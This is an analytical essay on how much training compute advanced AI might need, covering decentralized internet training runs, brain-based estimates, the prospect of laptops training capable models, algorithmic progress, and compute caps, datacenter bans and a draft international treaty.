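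The system coped well as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and its loss stayed only slightly above that of a comparison run on a dedicated cluster. Pluralis could accept only about a third of the 612 internet addresses that applied, but more machines would not necessarily have helped. The last part of the model was the bottleneck, and Pluralis chose not to add machines there because more copies might have drifted further apart, slowing learning by more than the extra machines sped it up.

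Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because most machines only run the model and send back their attempts at a problem. These machines can use a copy of the model that is a few updates old. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 collected attempts from over 800 machines this way, and the machines generating them did four times as much computation as those updating the model. However, INTELLECT-2 started from an existing model, QwQ-32B.

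### How far this could scale

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs conducted over the internet grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier training compute grew fivefold a year. The internet runs were still about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, in 2031.

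The runs of 2026 suggest slower growth. If the record kept growing 20-fold a year, it would pass 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, but Covenant-72B was no larger than the biggest runs Epoch AI had counted in 2025, and Pluralis-8B was smaller. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, Colossus 2 could do all the computation for Covenant-72B in 18 minutes and for Pluralis-8B in 70 seconds.

The gap in speed may also be wider than Epoch AI thought. It put the Templar network at 9 × 10^17 useful FLOP/s, about 300 times less than a leading datacenter of the time. But Lidin and colleagues report that each participant processed about 12 million tokens every 20 minutes. With an average of 17 participants, that is about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's figure.

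Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to stop these runs from growing. It calculates that stronger compression alone would have let INTELLECT-1's network train a model eight times as large, which would use 64 times the compute if the training text grew in proportion. But it admits that many of the techniques haven't been tested at large scale or together.

The harder problem is finding enough machines, and Epoch AI uses two earlier networks to gauge the limits. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, 100 days of training would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as GPT-4's training took. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment. Bitcoin machines can't train language models, but the same money spent on AI chips would pay for a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

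Pluralis's results give a similar figure for home machines. At 24% utilization, 60,000 RTX 5090s, as many cards as Salad has active in a day, would perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days of training. That is also about GPT-4's total, but the run would need nearly 600 times as many machines as Pluralis had running at once, and it would waste some of the compute because so many copies of the model can't stay closely matched.

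From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that internet-wide networks could grow to between 30 and 3,000 times their 2025 size, but are unlikely to match the scale of frontier training this decade. Even the Bitcoin-sized run would use almost 70 times less compute than the 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI thinks a leading developer could use by 2030.

Large AI companies may also spread training runs across distant sites, but in a way that avoids most of these problems. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would average over 800 MW, nearly as much as Colossus 2, so most communication would stay within a site. Only a dozen copies of the model would have to exchange updates over long distances.

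## How little compute could human-level ability need?

The human brain is the best evidence that human-level ability might need far less computation than the largest training runs use. It learns physics, languages and how to run a company on about 20 watts, less than a third of what an ordinary laptop's charger supplies. Researchers estimate the computation needed by taking the number of operations per second that would be enough to do the brain's work and multiplying it by the time a person takes to grow up.

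### The brain's total by adulthood

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares several methods of estimation and draws on consultations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith relied most on counting the signals between neurons. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain's equivalent is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

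The brain's energy use roughly limits how much irreversible computation it can do. Its 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second at the Landauer minimum of 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favored low estimates. He also assumed a machine with enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy. One researcher who simulated a brain couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths, so his program had to regenerate the wiring at every step.

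Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds. The table multiplies this by the low, central and high speeds and shows how long several machines would take to do the same computation at 40% utilization.

| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | Total by age 20 (FLOP) | 10^13 FLOP/s laptop | RTX 5090 | 10^15 FLOP/s machine | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6 × 10^21 | 50 years | 2.4 years | 6 months | 14 seconds |
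| 10^15 | 6 × 10^23 | 5,000 years | 240 years | 50 years | 24 minutes |
| 10^17 | 6 × 10^25 | 500,000 years | 24,000 years | 5,000 years | 40 hours |

The central estimate of the total is close to 10^24 FLOP. Training GPT-4 took about 30 times as much, and training Grok 4 about 800 times as much. But 10^24 FLOP is still far too much for a laptop, even one from the mid-2030s. A hundred H100s could do that much computation in six months, so a small cluster could run a training method exactly as efficient as the brain.

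These totals are also for human-level ability, whereas Scholl's claim is about superintelligence. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated from the Go program AlphaGo Zero that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. If the same held for general ability, the central total would rise to between 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Go is a narrow basis for estimating this, though no better estimate seems to be available.

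### A brain-sized model trained the usual way

The totals above are for a hypothetical method that learns as efficiently as a brain. Training a brain-sized model with current methods would take far more compute.

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) assumes that a model does about 10 FLOP per parameter each time it runs, and that one run should do as much computation as the brain does in a second. Under these assumptions, Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation corresponds to a model with 10^14 parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training that model would take 2 × 10^15 tokens and 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP, two million times the central estimate of the brain's total computation. A person taking in one token per second would need over 60 million years to take in that much text.

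The difference has two possible explanations. The brain may use a much better learning algorithm, in which case copying it would save an enormous amount of compute. Or the brain may be a very large model that gets little training, because a human lifetime is short. A large model can learn more from each example, so large brains may have evolved because they can learn enough in that time. In that case, a developer with plenty of text could get similar results by training a smaller model for longer, as developers already do, and the brain would not prove that a method needing much less compute exists.

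A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* made a rough comparison that fits the second explanation. The parts of the brain that handle language perhaps do 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP while a person grows up, which is 30 to 300 times less than the 3 × 10^23 used to train GPT-3, though methods have improved a lot since GPT-3 came out in 2020. The brain also learns from 100 to 1,000 times less language. Byrnes accepts that this explanation is partly right but doubts that it accounts for most of the difference. He thinks the brain stores much less than its number of synapses suggests, and that people's skills level off too early for their brains to be badly undertrained.

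Forecasters have already tried to derive a training requirement from the brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers would be able to afford the compute for human-level AI. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* explains that the compute needed to run such a system can't be converted directly into the compute needed to train it, so Cotra had to assume a number of parameters and work from there. Alexander's later *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds her premises impressively accurate but her conclusion about twenty years too late. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the required compute was the hard part of the problem, and that she got it seriously wrong. The error in her forecast suggests that 10^30 FLOP is too high, but it is much less useful for judging whether the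 true figure is 10^27 or 10^21.

### Byrnes's case for a single gaming computer

Byrnes puts the brain's computation well below Carlsmith's central figure. He thinks the brain has closer to 10^14 synapses than 10^15, and that one FLOP per signal is plenty, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. He also argues that a program written to do what the brain does would need far less compute than a simulation of the brain's cells.

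His example is a pocket calculator. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or simulate every transistor in a calculator multiplying them, which takes thousands of times as long. Games consoles show the same effect. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz, and programs that imitated it well enough to play its games ran on 25-megahertz PCs. A nearly perfect imitation needed a 3-gigahertz PC.

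Byrnes would divide the brain's figure by perhaps 100 for this reason, though he says he has no justification for the number. He keeps 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit. That is close to the 8.3 × 10^13 he quotes for the RTX 4090, the top gaming card when he wrote, which is why he gave 75% odds that one gaming PC could run human-level AI. His standard for "human-level" is high, since the AI must be able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann.

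Memory is a weaker part of the case. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, more than the RTX 4090's 24, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He left his odds unchanged, partly because he expects researchers to find ways around a shortage of memory.

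Another reader objected that graphics cards are fast only at multiplying dense blocks of numbers. Because most possible connections between neurons don't exist, a card would spend most of its time multiplying by zero and would need about 10^17 FLOP/s to match a brain. It would also have to fetch the connection strengths from memory repeatedly, which the reader estimated would take about 100 RTX 4090s. Byrnes answered that the brain holds far less information than it has synapses, so a program could store that information compactly. The reader replied that compact storage requires extra computation. They didn't resolve the disagreement, and a factor of 100 in hardware could decide whether the system runs on a gaming PC or a small cluster.

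Byrnes's odds are all for running a finished system, not for training one, which can take far more compute. Carlsmith mentions an image-recognition model that takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

Byrnes expects the ratio of training computation to one year's running computation to be tiny for a brain-like method. Raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year's work by that engineer. For today's kind of AI, he cites an estimate of several hundred million. If the ratio is 20 for a brain-like system and a gaming PC can run it, gaming PCs can train it too.

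In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes guesses, without giving a probability, that one consumer graphics card could train human-level AI from random values, using a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. He thinks this might take many months on one card, but expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks.

These figures differ by up to a factor of ten, which is not much for a guess of this kind. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take an RTX 5090 almost eight years. Two weeks on ten H100s is about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, or nearly two years on the 5090. To finish within about nine months, the 5090 would need a method that takes only 2 × 10^21 FLOP. All three figures are 30 to 300 times below the central brain total, so they depend on Byrnes being right that Carlsmith's estimate is much too high.

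With the full hundredfold reduction, twenty years of a brain's computation would total between 6 × 10^19 and 6 × 10^20 FLOP. An ordinary laptop today could do that in six months to five years. The claim that today's laptops could train human-level AI therefore depends largely on the one factor that Byrnes doesn't justify.

### What evolution did in advance

People who doubt the comparison with the brain often point out that newborns don't learn from scratch. In the LessWrong discussion of Scholl's claim, one participant argued that human learning seems to take little compute because evolution had already done much of the learning and stored the results in the genome. A model trained on a laptop from random values wouldn't have that advantage.

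The usual reply is that the genome is too small to store the strength of each connection in the brain. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* puts the genome at about 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits, and the brain at 10^14 synapses. That is one bit for every 17,000 synapses, even if the whole genome described the brain, so a person has to learn nearly all of the connection strengths. Byrnes adds that humans have evolved only a little since their ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and that the same brain design later proved good at farming, science and building rockets, none of which evolution had selected for.

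The size of the genome limits how much knowledge evolution could have passed on, but not how much searching it took to find the brain's design. A safe's combination is only a few digits long, but finding it can take thousands of attempts. Evolution may have needed hundreds of millions of years to find a short set of instructions for building a very good learner. Because every extra neuron uses energy, that learner's design may also be unusually efficient and hard to match.

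Byrnes thinks researchers can avoid repeating evolution's search because they can study a working brain, and he expects a small team to be able to find the remaining settings by trial and error. If he is right, the head start evolution gave the brain makes the method hard to discover but adds little to the compute needed for the final training run.

### Whether anyone can recover the method

Nobody knows how the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, works. It has about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. Byrnes says researchers have published dozens of contradictory theories of what the layers do, and that the simulations built on them are toys. Decades of work and billions of dollars haven't changed this. The brain proves that an efficient learner can exist, but people may never work out how to build one.

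Some critics argue that if a much better method existed, somebody would have found it. Byrnes answers that simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, can go unnoticed for a long time. Another objection is that language models will find the new method themselves. If they did, the companies with the most computing power would probably get it first. In 2025, Byrnes instead expected language models to help researchers as a search engine does, but not to do the research on their own.

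The commenter who made the Go estimate expects large clusters to come first for a different reason. The earliest version of a new method will probably be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses while growing up. Developers would run it on the clusters they already own. The commenter expects them to train a system this way that can automate much of AI research, and to do so more than a year before anyone can train superintelligence on a gaming card.

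### The cost of trial and error

The brain is evidence only for human-level ability. An AI can't surpass that level just by copying examples, because nobody has examples of superintelligent work. One critic in the LessWrong discussion concluded that developers would have to rely on reinforcement learning, which takes many attempts at each problem.

A rough calculation shows why this is hard on a small machine. Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters writes 100,000 tokens in each attempt at a difficult problem. At two operations per parameter per token, an attempt takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, each success takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP. In a year, the 10^13 FLOP/s laptop would produce about 60 successes, the 10^15 FLOP/s machine about 6,000, and Colossus 2 7 billion. These numbers leave out the compute needed to update the model and assume 40% utilization, which is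 optimistic for reinforcement learning.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go from 4.9 million games against itself. Someone who played ten games a day for twenty years would play 73,000. People learn more from each game, and a brain-like method might too, which would greatly reduce the compute needed for training. But people also stop improving at a human level. Byrnes compares brain-like AI to programs like AlphaGo Zero, which start with no knowledge and gradually improve, and he assumes that going past the human level would take only some extra training.

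### From the datacenter to the laptop

The participant who supplied the rough speeds argued that anyone confident that a datacenter has enough compute for human-level ability should guess that a laptop probably does too. This argument doesn't depend on facts about the brain. It is a claim about probability, so it can be tested with numbers.

At 40% utilization, the future cluster at 10^23 FLOP/s performs 1.3 × 10^30 FLOP in a year, and the future laptop at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 1.3 × 10^22. If the requirement is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from 10^18 to 10^30 FLOP, the cluster can always meet it within a year. The laptop can do so only if the requirement is below about 10^22.1 FLOP, which covers 4.1 of the 12 orders of magnitude and gives it a 34% chance.

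If the range starts at 10^21 instead, the laptop covers only 1.1 of 9 orders of magnitude and its chance falls to 12%. In general:

chance for the laptop = (22.1 − a) / (30 − a)

where 10^a is the lowest requirement considered possible. To give the laptop even odds, the range has to extend as far below the laptop as the cluster is above it. That means going down to about 10^14 FLOP, roughly what Goedecke's MacBook used in five minutes to learn to write children's stories. "Mostly guess that a laptop could" is reasonable only for someone who thinks superintelligence might take that little.

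The argument is weaker than it sounds. The eight orders of magnitude between a laptop and a datacenter seem few if the requirement could lie anywhere across thirty, say from 10^16 to 10^46 FLOP. But a person who is confident that a datacenter is enough has already ruled out everything above 10^30, and those eight are more than half of the 14 that remain.

Instead of an even spread, someone might use a bell curve, which makes one value most likely and others less likely the further they are from it. The next table includes three bell curves, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Each percentage is the chance that a year on the small machine is enough, given that a year on the 10^23 FLOP/s cluster is enough.

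| Assumption about the requirement | 10^15 FLOP/s machine | 10^13 FLOP/s laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread, 10^14 to 10^30 | 51% | 38% |
| Even spread, 10^18 to 10^30 | 34% | 18% |
| Even spread, 10^21 to 10^30 | 12% | 0% |
| Bell curve around 2 × 10^22 (a thousandth of GPT-4) | 46% | 14% |
| Bell curve around 6 × 10^23 (central brain total) | 20% | 3% |
| Bell curve around 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 1% | under 0.1% |

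The machines are the same in every row, but the faster one's chance of success ranges from 1% to 51%, depending almost entirely on the starting assumption. The participant was right that ruling out the laptop requires a specific view of how much compute is needed, but expecting it to succeed does too.

Estimates based on the brain give some guidance on where the range should start. The lowest total that follows from Byrnes's reasoning is 6 × 10^19 FLOP, so a range starting at 10^18 allows for methods that need up to 60 times less compute than that. A range starting at 10^21 excludes his lowest figures but includes his published guess of 2 × 10^22. Past small training runs give less guidance. Many models have been trained with under 10^21 FLOP and none came close to human-level general ability, but nearly all of them used variants of the same few methods.

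Success on a cluster would lower the top of the range. If a run of 10^28 FLOP produced superintelligence, we could rule out higher requirements, and the laptop's chance under the 10^18 assumption would rise from 34% to 41%.

### Possible in principle and discoverable soon

These percentages are about the method that would need the least compute of any that could exist, whether or not anyone ever finds it. They are therefore suitable for assessing Scholl's claim that a laptop could train superintelligence in principle, but not for predicting what a laptop will be able to do in 2035, which depends on the most compute-efficient method known by then.

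Human-level AI could need very little compute and still take a long time to develop. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying he wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually fit human-level AI on a home computer from 1995. He added that getting close to that might take a hundred years or a thousand. Byrnes makes a weaker claim about hardware but expects results far sooner. In 2025 he guessed that the new kind of AI would arrive in 5 to 25 years. He thought that once it began to look promising, it might need no more than 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. A government could rely on controlling large clusters for generations if Yudkowsky's dates are right, but perhaps for only a few years if Byrnes's are.

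A forecast therefore also needs the probability that someone will find such a method in time. Suppose there is a 34% chance that a method needing little enough compute for the 10^15 machine exists, and a 25% chance that someone finds it within twenty years if it does. The chance that it exists and is found in that time is then 8.5%. Trends in current methods are little help in estimating the 25%. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates of roughly threefold progress a year, but these measure improvements to language models, and Byrnes expects the breakthrough to come from something else.

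## When small machines could reach a fixed level, and how long limits could hold

Grok 4's training took 6.6 orders of magnitude more compute than a 10^13 FLOP/s laptop provides in a year. Better chips and better training methods both shrink that gap. Their effects multiply, so their yearly gains in orders of magnitude add up:

years until a laptop-year is enough = 6.6 ÷ (yearly gain from chips + yearly gain from methods)

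Epoch AI's trend for AI chips is 49% more performance per dollar each year, or 0.17 orders of magnitude. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given level to a third each year, that adds another 0.48, and the gap closes in about ten years. In that case, somebody could start training a model as good as Grok 4 on a new laptop in late 2036 and finish a year later.

Small runs have gained less from better methods than large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, drawing on work by Gundlach and colleagues, puts the gain at 1.5-fold a year (0.18 orders of magnitude) for small-scale pretraining. At that rate, the laptop needs about 19 years to reach the fixed level, compared with about 39 from better chips alone.

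| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Orders of magnitude a year | Years if laptop chips improve 49% a year | Years if they improve 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39 | 58 |
| 1.5-fold (small runs) | 0.18 | 19 | 23 |
| 3-fold (language models, 2012–2023) | 0.48 | 10 | 11 |
| 10-fold (Ho's guess for all training) | 1.0 | 6 | 6 |
| 16-fold (MIRI's median for catching up) | 1.2 | 5 | 5 |

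The most doubtful assumption is that chip price trends apply to laptops, since power limits a laptop's speed more than price does. The last column instead uses the past improvement rate of laptop chips, roughly 30% a year. The slower rate makes little difference when methods improve quickly but adds almost two decades when they don't improve at all.

The top row is also physically doubtful. To close the whole gap with chips, a laptop would have to reach about 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That is over a thousand times the central estimate by Ho and colleagues of what conventional chips could do on 100 watts. Even the 19-year projection requires a laptop to reach about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, close to that limit.

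The ten-year date also assumes that the laptop's owner knows the methods, which requires that companies not keep the important ones secret, and that the methods work on a small model. In ten years a laptop-year would provide about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, enough to train a model with about 7 billion parameters at 20 tokens each, and that model would have to do everything Grok 4 can. The two fastest rates may partly reflect learning from stronger models, so they are a poor guide to training from scratch. The date could also arrive sooner, because Grok 4 dates from July 2025. If methods have improved threefold a year since then, they have already closed 0.7 of the 6.6 orders of magnitude, which would make the date about a year earlier.

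A mistake in the size of the gap matters less than a mistake in the rates. A tenfold error in the gap moves the date by a year and a half at the faster of the two main rates and by three years at the slower one. Using one rate instead of the other moves it by nine years.

Grok 4 is only a convenient reference point. Anyone can already download a better model, so a laptop that could train a model like Grok 4 in 2036 would add little danger. Governments worry more about a level that no model has reached, and nobody knows how much computation that would take. If it took 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, the laptop would reach that level in about 12 years at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one. Pooling many home machines would make this possible sooner, though by less than their combined speed suggests.

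Meanwhile, laptops are falling further behind the frontier. Training compute for the largest models has grown fivefold a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude, while laptop chips improve by 0.17 orders a year. The raw gap therefore widens by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* expects training compute to grow only 2.5-fold to threefold a year once developers stop lengthening their runs. The gap would then widen by 0.2 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year and reach nine or ten orders in the mid-2030s, when a laptop would catch up with Grok 4.

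### Would better methods keep coming?

Every projection except the slowest assumes that researchers keep improving their methods for years. They do much of that work on the same clusters that a government might limit.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute it took to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it. He recorded the combined speed of the chips separately, because some innovations need many chips at once but very little total computation.

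The table shows six of them. The last column converts Barnett's totals into time on a gaming card at 40% utilization.

| Innovation | Purpose | Total FLOP | Speed of the chips (trillion FLOP/s) | Time on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 | 1 day |
| AdamW (2018) | Chooses the size of each correction | 1.8 × 10^19 | 329 | 2 days |
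| Transformer (2017) | Compares all the tokens in a passage | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 | 6 days |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps numbers in a workable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 | 19 days |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up the Transformer's comparisons | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 | 3 months |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads a model's training data structures over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 | Needs many chips |

Barnett also found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if regulators had limited each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to the speed of eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

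The published experiments don't include failed attempts or later work to check that a method still helped in larger models, so Barnett couldn't count these. He also left out post-training and whatever companies have kept secret. These omissions make innovation look as if it took less computing than it did. But under a cap, researchers would probably run smaller experiments, stop the bad ones earlier and look for ideas that suit small models.

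Innovation also takes more computation each year. Among innovations that took more than a negligible amount, the total computation used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the combined speed of the chips grew about 2.1-fold. If those trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will use about 10^24 FLOP, and the median set of hardware will be as fast as a thousand H100s. Barnett thought caps at those levels might slow progress.

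His count gives every innovation the same weight, however much it improved models. Gundlach and colleagues measured the improvements and found that most came from changes that help large runs far more than small ones. They infer that limits on compute would make such gains harder to discover and use, so a cap might slow algorithmic progress substantially. The two results are compatible. The Transformer's inventors needed less computation than a modern gaming card can do in a week, but most of the benefit appeared only when companies built much larger models. Under a cap, researchers could still invent things like the Transformer but would benefit less from them.

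Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also expect a large effect. They studied METR's time horizon, the length of tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long a person would take. Both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues assume that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, which implies that the time horizon grows in proportion to compute growth. Under OpenAI's own compute projections, which show growth slowing, AI systems would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The model assumes that AI systems can't speed up software research without more hardware, so it can't be used to rule out that possibility.

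### A stop in 2027 or a stop in 2029

The timing of a cap may matter as much as its size. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of datacenter bans tested this with the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI development by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The participant used the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the group, and stopped all growth in compute for training and experiments at different dates. The milestone used in the test was an "Automated Coder", which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

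| When compute stops growing | Automated Coder arrives | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

The later stop delays the Automated Coder by only about a year because it prevents further growth but leaves existing chips in use. By 2029, the companies in the simulation have added chips for two more years and are already close to the milestone.

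The participant also worked out by hand why the earlier stop has such a large effect:

1. Compute for experiments grows twofold to threefold a year, and ten times as much of it raises research effort about 2.5-fold. It therefore raises research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.55 each year.
2. Growth in the number of researchers and engineers adds a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2. Compute is therefore responsible for about 70% of the growth in research effort.
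3. Without more compute, research effort grows about 30% as fast. Software progress slows gradually, since the missing chips would have arrived over many years, and averages about half its normal speed over the first twelve years.
4. Larger training runs, which had supplied roughly the other half of AI progress, stop growing altogether. Half of the remaining half is a quarter, so three years of progress takes twelve.

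These inputs come from surveys, interviews and judgment. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a legal news site, Kokotajlo similarly guessed that research would go about three times slower with a tenth of the compute.

Three months after publishing the model, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. On that forecast, a stop at the start of 2027 would come a year and a half before the milestone, making it more like the 2029 case, in which the stop came a little over a year before.

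For a laptop owner, only the software part of the slowdown matters. If a cap halved the yearly gain from methods, the faster projection would lengthen from 10 years to 16, and the slower one from 19 to about 25. The 25-year figure may be too high, because methods for small training runs probably depend less on large clusters.

### If AI systems do the research

A cap might slow research much less if AI systems did most of the work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how AI systems could speed up research even without better chips. Systems able to handle the whole development cycle, from choosing questions to testing new models, would build better systems, which would then do the research faster.

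*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets out what this would require. Progress speeds up without extra people or chips if the product of three numbers is more than one:

- the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more growth in research effort
- the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more capable AI
- the percentage gain in capability from 1% better algorithms

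The paper estimates that each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the actual gain has been about 9% since coding agents came out. By this rough calculation, the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research is about 60% as strong as it needs to be, although it has been getting stronger.

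Progress could pass the threshold and still stall. Suppose half of a training run's compute goes to a part that AI systems are good at improving and half to a part they can't improve. If the first part came to need a hundredth of the compute, the whole run would still need 50.5% of what it did before. AI systems may make fast progress on work that is easy to check, such as speeding up a program, and then be limited by slower progress elsewhere.

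A cap on compute would tighten such bottlenecks, because AI systems doing research run on chips and need more chips for their experiments. In the AI Futures Model, even unlimited coding labour can raise research effort at most 15-fold. How well extra labour can replace experiments is still unclear. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure it, but their results were inconclusive. If labour is a good substitute, a modest cluster running AI researchers could keep improving methods tenfold a year or more, and a laptop might match Grok 4 in about six years.

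### Why a fixed threshold changes its meaning

Current law mostly uses compute to decide which models need closer oversight. The EU has two compute thresholds, neither of which bans anything. The Commission's threshold for general-purpose models is 10^23 FLOP. The AI Act's is 10^25 FLOP, above which a model counts as posing "systemic risks" and its developer has further duties.

Models trained with a fixed amount of compute become more capable over time, because developers learn to do more with it. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, will achieve in 2030 what would take about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. That is more than Grok 4's total, so models just above or just below the threshold will then be better than Grok 4.

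The number of models above the compute threshold also grows. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 estimate is 61 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. The projection leaves out many lesser-known models, as well as models made by further training an existing one.

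A regulator with limited staff could raise the compute threshold each year to keep the number of developers it covers manageable. That works for monitoring the most advanced models. To guard against a danger that arises at a fixed level of capability, the regulator would instead have to lower the threshold by a factor of three each year, covering more and more developers and eventually people with ordinary computers.

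### Stopping new datacenters

In 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders announced that he would introduce a bill for a moratorium on building new AI datacenters. He cited job losses, harm to democracy and to children, and the possibility of people losing control of superintelligent AI.

A construction ban limits growth, like the stops in the AI Futures Model, so its effect depends heavily on when it starts. In 100 days, Colossus 2 alone could already do about 15 times the computation used to train Grok 4. Participants in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about how long a stop would delay AI progress. One thought about half of algorithmic progress came from growing hardware, so ending that growth would cut the speed of AI progress to a quarter. Another expected that halting all chip production worldwide would multiply the time until AI can fully replace people by 1.3 to 3, adding no more than a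 few years.

A ban in one country would also leave other countries free to catch up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

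### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead and try to extend to every country. It would limit the size of training runs and unmonitored clusters.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Needs no approval |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor it, and developers may use only listed methods |
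| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only at a declared site open to inspection |

The ban on large runs is strict enough that DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have broken it. Scher and colleagues set the limit that low because nobody can predict how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because they expected methods to improve before any agreement took effect. The separate rule for existing models covers open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Governments can't recall those, but they can try to stop anyone from improving them with a lot more training.

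The two kinds of limit support each other. Sixteen H100s need about a week at full speed to perform 10^22 operations, or 18 days at 40% utilization. At that utilization, they would need about five years to reach 10^24, so breaking the ban with an unmonitored cluster of that size would be very slow.

Today's home users would stay well below the 10^22 operations that require approval. An RTX 5090 performs about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in a year of training, a quarter of that amount. But a laptop with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, which might exist in the mid-2030s, would pass the threshold in about nine and a half months. The draft also limits a cluster's total memory to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 GB. If inspectors counted a laptop's main memory, which its graphics cores share, eleven of today's 128 GB laptops in one building could exceed the limit.

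Scher and colleagues also propose restricting research, which they call controversial and normally a bad idea. They do so mainly because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling. If methods improve threefold a year, governments would have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster threefold a year to keep the same protection. Starting from 16 H100s, the limit would fall below one H100 in three years. After six years it would be about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, the speed of a basic MacBook Pro today. If methods improved 1.5-fold a year, the limit would take about 16 years to fall that far.

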